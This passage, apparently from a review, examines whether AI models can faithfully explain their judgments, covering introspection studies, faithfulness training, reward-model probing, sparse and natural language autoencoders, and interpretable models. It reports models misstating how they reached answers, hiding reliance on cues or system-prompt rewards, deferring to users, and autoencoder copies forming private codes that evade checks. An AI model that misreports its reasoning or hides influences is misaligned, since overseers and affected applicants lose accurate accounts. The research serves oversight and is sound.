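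However, the conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later gave them a list of the attributes to rate. A hiring manager who is swayed by an applicant's name has no such list, and would have a reason not to mention the name. Nisbett and Wilson could still be right about influences like that. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so a judge's confidence in their self-knowledge is poor evidence that they have any.

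### Giving a model weights it can't guess

The method has an extra problem with language models, because their training text includes a great deal about what people want from a home. A model could therefore report sensible weights without any information about how it makes its own judgments. Researchers avoid this by giving the model new preferences and then asking about those.

Betley and colleagues (2025) did this with broad tendencies in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. The models could then report which tendency they had, although no example described it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) mentions another case from the same work, in which models trained to write insecure code produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

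Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended the idea to exact weights. They worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators.
2. Each agent's options differed on five attributes. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.
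3. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each agent. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
4. The models made 50 new choices for each agent, and a logistic regression estimated the weights they were actually using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.
5. In separate sessions, with no choices in view, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The researchers averaged ten reports per agent.

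In the second experiment, they also fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the agents, then tested the models on the other half. In the third, they asked about 100 new agents whose preferences they had not changed. Here the models relied on their native weights, meaning their existing assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
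|---|---|---|
| Implanted weights, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted weights, after training on reports too | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that common sense was almost no help in guessing the implanted weights, so the models must have learned something from the choices and been able to report it later.

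A correlation of 0.54 is still too low for a refusal notice. If both sets of weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, a report that correlates at 0.54 gets the direction of an attribute right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing. At 0.74, it is right about three-quarters of the time. So even with the trained models, perhaps one applicant in four would get a report that a factor had helped when it had hurt, or the reverse. Most of these errors would involve attributes with small weights.

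Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' correlations are close to the best ones for people, at around 0.80. The comparison is rough because the human figure averages correlations calculated for each person, whereas the models' figure pools the attributes of all the agents.

The result for native weights is the most relevant to real evaluators, such as hiring models, because their weights aren't randomly implanted. It is also harder to interpret, because a model's native weights probably resemble ordinary human preferences, and a guess about what people usually want would correlate with them. Training may have taught the models to report their weights more accurately, or it may partly have taught them to make better guesses about what people want.

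Plunkett and colleagues also say that they did not test whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices may have incidentally taught the models to give matching descriptions, without any process that examines how they choose.

### Did this answer depend on that information?

Weights describe how a model decides in general, but an applicant usually wants to know what affected one decision. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report this for information included with a question. Suppose a manager writes, "I think the second candidate is stronger", and an LLM agrees. If the LLM would have chosen that candidate anyway, the manager has an independent second opinion. Otherwise, the LLM is only repeating the manager's view, though its reply can look identical.

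The researchers mostly used trivia questions, and added a suggestion that the answer was X. They defined influence by taking the suggestion away:

1. The model answers with the suggestion present.
2. It answers the same question four times without it.
3. The suggestion counts as influential if the model answered X with it and at most once without it.
4. It counts as non-influential if the model did not answer X with it, or answered X at least three times without it.
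5. If the model answered X with the suggestion and exactly twice without it, the researchers drop the case.

Four repeats are few when a model is unsure of its answer. If it would answer X 40% of the time without help, the rule labels an answer of X as influenced 48% of the time and as uninfluenced 18% of the time, and drops the remaining 35% (figures are rounded). But clear cases are common enough that human annotators questioned only 8 of 100 labels they checked, all from cases where a trained model's statement disagreed with the label.

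Each model had to end its answer with a line that named the information it relied on, or "none". Zhou and colleagues counted both omissions and false attributions as errors, and combined them into a balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases where the line names the information + share of non-influential cases where it doesn't)

A model that always writes "none" gets ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, and so does one that always names the suggestion.

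Eleven frontier models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was ½ × (0.71 + 0.35) = 0.53. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others, which gives 0.66. A test that counted only omissions would have ranked GPT-5 mini first.

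### Training the line that the user reads

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models with a method called CREDIT. Each model answers questions and writes its own final line. The researchers find out which information was influential by comparing the model's answers with and without it. They correct the final line where it was wrong, leave the reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. The method needs no human labeling.

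Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on suggestions from users rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the other three models reached 0.85 to 0.90. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples with the labels shuffled, its accuracy stayed at 0.50, so the gain did not come from practice at writing the line.

A model could also score 0.76 to 0.89 overall by naming the suggestion whenever its answer agrees with it, because a model rarely gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it. The harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where this rule scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on that test from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model had learned more than to notice agreement.

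Where the acknowledgment appears matters a lot. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning in the training examples, saying that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. The resulting model acknowledged suggestions in its reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50. Users see only the answer and the final line, so they would have missed the influence that a developer reading the reasoning would have seen.

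CREDIT's training data covered four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, software tool results, and answers from another AI. The table shows Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on three of these and on three kinds that were not in the training data.

| Kind of information | Untrained | Trained on users' suggestions only | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
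| Tool result | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Data attached to the question (new) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise (new) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt (new) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone made the reports about tool results worse. The model had learned that the line should contain either "your suggested answer" or "none", and it wrote "none" in 63 of the 75 cases where a tool result had changed its answer. Broader training fixed this and carried over to two of the new kinds. It barely helped with notes in the system prompt, where the company that deploys a model puts its instructions. This gap matters for disclosure because an employer's preferences would probably be there.

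Even with all four kinds, the model was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases, or about one in six. In 32 of the 50 omissions the researchers examined, the model presented the influenced answer as its own knowledge. When one prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, balanced accuracy reached only 0.75. The gains on new kinds of information also shrank when the researchers changed the wording.

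The definition of influence also has a gap, because it treats information that only reinforces an answer as non-influential. If a CV and a reference letter contain the same decisive fact, a model that reported "none" for both would be correct by this definition.

### Rewarding explanations for matching behaviour

Other researchers have tried to make whole passages of reasoning more faithful, not only one-line explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its chain of thought helped a second model predict what the first model would do in a related case. In their main setting, the related case was the same question without a planted cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is no. The model received a high reward if it admitted relying on a cue that had changed its answer, and a low reward if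 it claimed to rely on one that hadn't.

When a chain of thought misled the second model, the first model rewrote it to acknowledge the cue, and the researchers used the rewritten version for training. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model went from recognising 12% of the answers influenced by the cue to recognising 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

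In one example, a woman ate the last doughnut after her husband said he was saving it. The user asks whether this was wrong and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model mentions the user's opinion but doesn't state that it affected the answer. It calls the act minor and answers no. After training, it argues that eating the doughnut was wrong, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then answers no. Training led the model to disclose its deference to the user but did not reduce it.

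These gains depended heavily on the type of test. With planted cues, the combined score for recognising influence and its absence rose by about 35 points. With more varied questions, such as the same question about a different substance, the second model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and in some cases the rise came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two settings.

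The method also did poorly with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts connect this to older evidence that language models handle negation badly. If the weakness extends to unfavourable evidence in general, it would be a serious problem for refusal notices, because they list the things that counted against someone.

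In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) separated noticing an influence from disclosing it. Their test inserts a word or phrase and checks whether the model's decision changes. For example, a model might read that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and decide that Jordan wanted to help. If adding "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the decision to Jordan wanting to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

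The researchers first trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from near zero to between 0.54 and 0.66, depending on the model and the kind of insertion. But the models' written explanations still did not mention the insertions, and often stated that the word had no effect.

Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for mentioning an insertion if and only if the insertion had changed the decision. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.66 on new questions from the training datasets and 0.69 on other datasets. When half of the insertions are influential and the two kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.66 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

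As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, a model that had learned to acknowledge an influence in one form did not do so in another. A vendor that wants truthful notices should therefore train and test the model on writing the notices themselves, and not assume that good reasoning or good yes-or-no answers will carry over.

Transfer is sometimes better. Doi and colleagues removed one word at a time to find the most influential word in a text, and trained models to name that word. When the larger model classified posts as positive or negative, removing the word it named reversed its answer 14% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. Even removing the words used for training reversed the answer only 30% of the time. Models that had learned to name important words also got better at rewriting a sentence so that their own answer would change.

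### Self-knowledge or a learned prediction?

A model trained on thousands of examples of its own behaviour might learn to predict that behaviour as an outsider would. Alternatively, it might draw on information about itself that an outsider lacks, which researchers call "privileged access". To test for this, they train one model to predict its own behaviour and a different model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data, then compare the two. Morris and colleagues used a similar test with observers.

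*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that trained models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test whether a model can report a hint's influence on its answer. Qwen3-8B was given multiple-choice questions with a hint, then asked whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. After training, it got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained to answer the same questions about Qwen. The untrained Qwen got both right only 8.9% of the time, mainly because it hardly ever predicted a change.

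A model can tell whether a hint changed its answer without examining its own reasoning. It has to know what it would have answered without the hint. Qwen can work that out by answering the question again internally, which amounts to running a counterfactual test on itself, but Llama has to guess Qwen's mistakes. Plunkett and colleagues raise this point about the study by Binder and colleagues, and call such self-simulation a very limited kind of introspection.

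*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* raises the further objection that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two differ in training data or design.

Other results go against privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* studied odd behaviour that arose naturally. For example, Google's Gemma misread what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables named "max" and "min". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour, using separate versions of each model for its own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models were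 no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, than at predicting other models'.

The studies probably disagree partly because they asked different kinds of questions. In the study by Li and colleagues, success depended on knowing Qwen's answer to a particular question, which Qwen can reproduce. In *Would this change your answer?*, the models could see the whole conversation and the proposed edit, so an outsider had most of the relevant information. Mayne and colleagues found an intermediate result, in which a model's own explanations predict its behavior slightly better than another model's explanations do.

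### Reports that follow a changing model

The best evidence for a real link between a model's reports and its behaviour comes from cases where the behaviour changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state whether removing a cue would change its answer. The training labels all described the model's original behaviour, but training shifted that behaviour somewhat, so some labels became wrong.

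A model that had only memorised the pattern in the labels would keep describing its old behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's reports matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgments about Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals of users' requests.

The researchers also trained Qwen on Llama's labels instead of its own. Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, even though the two models' correct explanations agree on only 53% of questions. But its accuracy about itself was 69%, compared with 88% when it was trained on its own labels.

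In a further test, Guo and colleagues taught the model to give particular answers to nonsense questions about invented things, without explaining those answers. In 90.5% of cases, the model then correctly reported how a hint affected its answers. A model that had received the explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted those effects only at chance.

But the link is fragile. It appeared only when the researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, the reports described the old model better than the new one. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of labels that were correct for the current model, and the link appeared when 70% were correct but not when 60% were. They describe their setting as deliberately narrow because each model learned about one kind of cue. They do not claim that the models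 are aware of their own thinking.

### Does it matter for the truth of the report?

Suppose a refusal notice states that the applicant would have been accepted with two more years of work experience. The statement is true if the model would have accepted the same application with those two years added, whether the model produced the statement by examining its own processing, simulating the other case or applying a rule learned from examples. An assistant who had watched a loan officer make ten thousand decisions could report the officer's weights truthfully, and possibly better than the officer could.

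The source affects how far one can trust the next report. A prediction learned from examples is reliable for the kinds of factors in those examples but can fail badly on others, as it did for the model trained only on users' suggestions. A model with real access to its own processing might be able to report a factor that nobody had thought to train it on. There is little evidence of this so far. In nearly all the successful experiments, the researchers named the factors and the model only had to state whether, or how much, they mattered.

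Open-ended reports are harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, training on full explanations of odd behaviour made the larger of two models better at attributing its answers to planted cues but did not improve the smaller one. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations described in confident terms specific effects that often didn't occur. An applicant turned down because of their name needs a report that mentions the name unprompted, and these methods have not been shown to produce one reliably.

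Training an evaluator to explain itself can also change its judgments. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, the trained model kept both its original answers, with and without the hint, on only about 80% of questions, despite the penalty for drifting. An employer that trained a hiring model this way would need to validate it again. If an outside model can learn to predict the evaluator equally well, it would be safer to train that model to write the reports and leave the evaluator unchanged.

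A change in judgments can make the reports look better than they are. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions influenced each model only once, at the start, and rewarded explanations that matched those labels throughout. They warn that some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions drifting towards the labels. If so, the explanations became true partly because the behaviour changed to fit them.

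Training a model to behave as its explanations describe may sometimes be desirable. Li and colleagues suggest doing this deliberately when the explanation is a better standard than the behaviour. A lender whose notices cite only debt and credit history could train its model until nothing else affected the decision. The notices would be true from then on, but they still wouldn't explain refusals by the earlier model.

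## Can examining a model's internals show what it assesses?

Developers can train a language model to write better explanations, but most reward models output only a number. To find out what these models reward, people have to test them from outside or look inside them.

In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scores two explanations of what mitochondria do in a cell. It gives 1.23 to a short, correct explanation and −0.92 to a long, wrong one. The scores don't show whether the model penalised the error, the length or both.

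The developer may not know either, because of how reward models learn. The model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, h, and a final layer combines them into the reward r:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Training uses pairs of responses, a and b, of which people preferred one. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers a is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))), where r_a and r_b are the two responses' scores, and training raises this probability for the responses people chose. For example, the gap of 2.15 between the two mitochondria answers gives a 90% predicted probability that a person prefers the short one. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that people may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and politeness when they choose, but the training data contain only the choice.

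### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten reward models without examining their internals. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Because this method tests every token, it doesn't require guessing which words might matter, as counterfactual tests do.

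The rankings differed greatly between models, even some from the same developer, so a finding about one reward model may not hold for the one a company uses. One small model gave "LOVE" 4.56, among its highest scores, and gave "killers" −9.31 and "blacks" −9.25, near its lowest. The researchers also found systematically low scores for references to Jews and homosexuals, and suggest that training against harmful responses may have caused this. If so, a developer could truthfully say that it had trained a model to avoid harm, while the model was using the mention of a minority as a proxy for harm.

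The scores also depended on the wording of the question. With the "greatest thing" prompt, the models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, and a negative version reversed this. Common words scored too high.

One-word answers are an unusual test, and a model may weigh features differently in a page of text. However, the researchers found similar biases when they searched for longer sequences that scored highly. The method also can't show why a word scores badly.

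### Present in the model or used in the judgment?

Looking inside a model means examining its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the activations alone. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about that property.

Huo and colleagues built MRMBench, a set of six probing tasks. For each task, they kept the reward model fixed, trained a probe on h from roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, and tested it on about 1,000 more. The table shows probe accuracy for two reward models and for an ordinary chat model from the same family as the first reward model.

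| Property, with two possible labels | Reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Chat model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Reward model RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 80.4% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

The chat model comes within five points of GPM on everything except harmlessness, although it writes replies rather than scoring them. Some of the high figures may also reflect uneven labels in the test data. Probes on four other reward models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, which would happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the probes always predicted it. The clearest result is for harmlessness, where one reward model's probe reached 90.9% and another's did little better than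 chance.

Even a very accurate probe can't show that the reward depends on the feature it detects. Suppose the final layer receives only two numbers, h₁ for the response's length and h₂ for its correctness, with weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. A probe could read the length perfectly from h₁, but length would have no effect on the reward.

Huo and colleagues nevertheless try to infer which qualities a reward relies on. They find the centre of each labelled group of responses and measure how far a new response's h lies from it. If h lies close to the harmlessness centres, for example, they conclude that the reward relies on harmlessness. In the example with two numbers, a long response could lie close to the centre of the "verbose" group, and the method would then imply that the reward relies on verbosity, even though verbosity has a weight of zero. The distances seem useful as a measure of confidence.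 Using them in training raised a language model's win rate on one benchmark by 5.2 points.

To find out whether a model's judgment uses some piece of information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes. Karvonen and Marks did this with hiring decisions. They found directions in the activations that tracked race and gender, and neutralised them while the models judged résumés. The race and gender gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, which is good evidence that the decisions had been using that information.

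### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A probe can only find properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a network that works from the activations without labels, learning a large dictionary of directions and learning to rebuild each activation from just a few of them. Many of the directions correspond to recognisable things, such as Texas.

However, training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so someone has to name the directions afterwards, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Usually a person or another model reads the texts in which a direction is most active and looks for what they share. The name may then describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the direction responds to. Psychologists had a similar problem naming what the Pd scale measured.

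An attribution graph shows how such directions influence one another between the prompt and the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that a "Texas" direction became active first and led to the answer "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas direction with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

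Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best available standard because the test could have refuted the explanation. However, the graph describes a substitute model that researchers train to imitate the original while keeping its parts visible, and the substitute may get the same answers in a different way. The intervention reduces this worry because researchers see its effect in the original model's output. Analyzing each prompt also takes a lot of human work.

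The same research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false explanation of how it added 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

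The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had learned to add separately. Its explanation describes a good way to add 36 and 59, so nobody could have told by reading it that the model used a different method. Changing the numbers wouldn't easily reveal this either, because both methods give the same answer when they work.

This kind of error wouldn't matter for many disclosures. If two procedures always give the same score, every feature has the same attribute weight under both, so a list of what raised or lowered the score would be equally true of either. But EU law entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", and a description of carrying the 1 would get the procedure wrong.

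### Translating activations into text

A newer kind of tool writes out in English what an activation contains. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description of it.
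2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies so that the rebuilt activation comes closer to the original.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's versions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

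In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this account.

The researchers also used edited descriptions to try to change the model's answers. They asked the model for an odd number, but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. After this, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation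 affected the choice, but doubt that this shows a belief about rewards, since the intervention might affect an instruction or a simple leaning towards even numbers in the same way.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, for example, the verbaliser might name a king or a book that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to look for themes, especially ones that recur at several points in a text, and confirm them by other means. Reading every activation also takes a lot of computation, because each description takes about 500 tokens.

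*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models' mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Describing models' internal activity in words has proved easier, and Anthropic already builds monitoring tools on this approach, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift away from complete explanation a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

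Lindsey says such tools are becoming more important partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Who checks the translation?

A natural language autoencoder's description of an activation is tested by whether the activation can be rebuilt from it. Šekrst and Geld object that this tests only whether the description identifies the activation. A shelf mark is enough to find a library book, but a reader learns little from it about the book's contents.

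Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing one claim at a time in the descriptions from a publicly available autoencoder and rebuilding the activation. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference. The real share is probably higher, since the same kind of test often failed to detect a topic known to be in the activation. Still, a good overall score clearly doesn't show that each claim is correct.

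In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew exactly what each text contained, the two copies also developed private codes, in which the verbaliser used a false word that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. Replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output exposed these codes. In the affected parts of the descriptions, the share of claims that the rebuilding depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

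A translator's answers can also come from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier tools that answer questions about activations. Neither did better on average than a model that saw only the original text. The researchers then taught facts about invented people to the translator but not to the model under study. When asked about that model's activations, the translator gave those facts 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the tool and the question. It could only have learned them in its own training. An employer that used a translator to study a hiring model could therefore get answers about applicants that came from the translator and not from the hiring model.

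For a disclosure, the most important test is whether a translation of the model's activations shows what influenced a judgment. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether it had caused the error. An LLM judge then tried to determine whether the square was the cause from the autoencoder's description of the activation at that square.

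The judge's accuracy improved early in the autoencoder's training, then levelled off. Supplying the verbaliser with activations from more layers and more of the text didn't help either, although it helped with most other tasks. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study in which several tools of this kind, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting the effect of editing the prompt.

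Researchers are making the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, slowed the growth of false claims by changing what the reconstructor has to predict. But a description can accurately state what an activation contains without showing whether the judgment used it. These tools, like feature attribution, are therefore most useful for suggesting what to change before rerunning the model.

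As another check, Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that an independent probe can always read certain content from it. In a very small language model, this probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. Rewriting the descriptions to cheat the reconstructor lowered the figure only to 95% with the training, but to 51%, about chance, without it. The probe checks only whether the content is present, but the results show that developers can make a model easier to inspect before anyone has to explain it.

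### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) goes much further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. For decisions about bail or loans, she wants developers to build models that people can read directly.

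Her best-known example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, as COMPAS does. It predicts an arrest if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can apply them without help and notice if the court has the wrong number of prior offences. They also make it obvious that the prediction depends on age and sex, which some people will find unacceptable. But like COMPAS, they predict arrests rather than offences.

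Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a readable model need not be less accurate when data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or payment history. She says many different models usually predict about equally well on such data, and some of them are likely to be simple. In a competition where FICO asked for explanations of a black-box credit model, her group instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as neural networks trained on the same data.

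Her case is weaker for essays and interviews, because their text doesn't come with a measure of argument quality. The essay scorer f = 0.9L + 0.1A is easy to understand, but a person or another system has to rate the quality of the argument to supply A.

### Exact weights and wrong names

A concept bottleneck model reaches its verdict in two stages. One part of the model turns an image or text into scores for named concepts, and a second, usually simple, part calculates the verdict from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs, and identified birds using concepts such as wing colour. A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur score can correct it and see how the grade changes.

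But a concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to give a handwritten digit two scores, one for whether it was a 4 and one for whether it was a 5. They then used only those scores to decide whether other digits were odd or even. The model did clearly better than chance, although neither score was meant to distinguish between those digits. The scores are decimals, and a 9 usually looks more like a 4 than a 1 does, so a slightly higher score for "4" gives a clue to which digit it is.

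Now suppose a vendor sells an essay grader that works like this:

grade = 0.8 × argument + 0.2 × grammar

The vendor publishes both weights, and they are exact. But the part of the model that scores "argument" has learned the essay scorer's formula, 0.9L + 0.1A. One more standard deviation of length adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the grade, while one more of argument quality adds only 0.08. The vendor may well have checked the argument score against expert ratings and found a respectable correlation of 0.75. Telling students that "argument counts for 80% of your grade" would report the published weights correctly but badly mislead them about which qualities of their essays determined the grade.

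Rounding each concept score to yes or no reduces such extra information, but some can still remain. A more direct check is to pad an essay and see whether the argument score changes.

Reward models with named dimensions have the same problem. ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024), scores a response on 19 dimensions, such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Most dimensions correlated strongly with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each of the others to bring the correlation to zero.

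This removes the correlation, but it can also create a bias in the other direction. For the essay scorer, the multiple that does it is 0.97:

f − 0.97L = 0.1A − 0.07L

The corrected score is uncorrelated with essay length, but it would be false to say that the scorer ignores length. If the argument stays the same, the score falls by 0.07 for each extra standard deviation of length. The formula needs this penalty because better arguers write longer essays, which would otherwise make the score correlate with length.

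Oprea and Bâra keep an ordinary reward model and add four named features: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how closely it matches the prompt in meaning. In simplified form, the reward is

r = (score from the text) + (weighted named features) + (interactions between the two)

A reader can see the weight for length, but the first term comes from the whole text and may also depend on length. If it does, the published weight is only part of the model's real attribute weight for length.

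### Does readability cost accuracy?

Whether a concept model is less accurate than an ordinary one seems to depend on the images it has to judge. In the study by Koh and colleagues, the concept models graded knees slightly more accurately than an ordinary model, but they identified only 76% to 80% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary model. People also had to label the concepts in the training images, which adds expense.

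For reward models, the evidence is encouraging but indirect. According to Christian and colleagues, ArmoRM ranked 20th on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. A model with named dimensions could therefore compete with ordinary ones, although the models on that list differ in many other ways. Oprea and Bâra's named features improved all ten models they tested. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored below 0.74 without the features and up to 0.84 with them. But these readable features were added to unreadable models, so the improvement doesn't show how well they would do alone.

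A lender that scores tables of financial records therefore has the least justification for using a model it can't interpret. It can build an interpretable model from the same data, compare the two on past loans, and measure how much accuracy it would lose.

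## Can an outsider check a disclosure?

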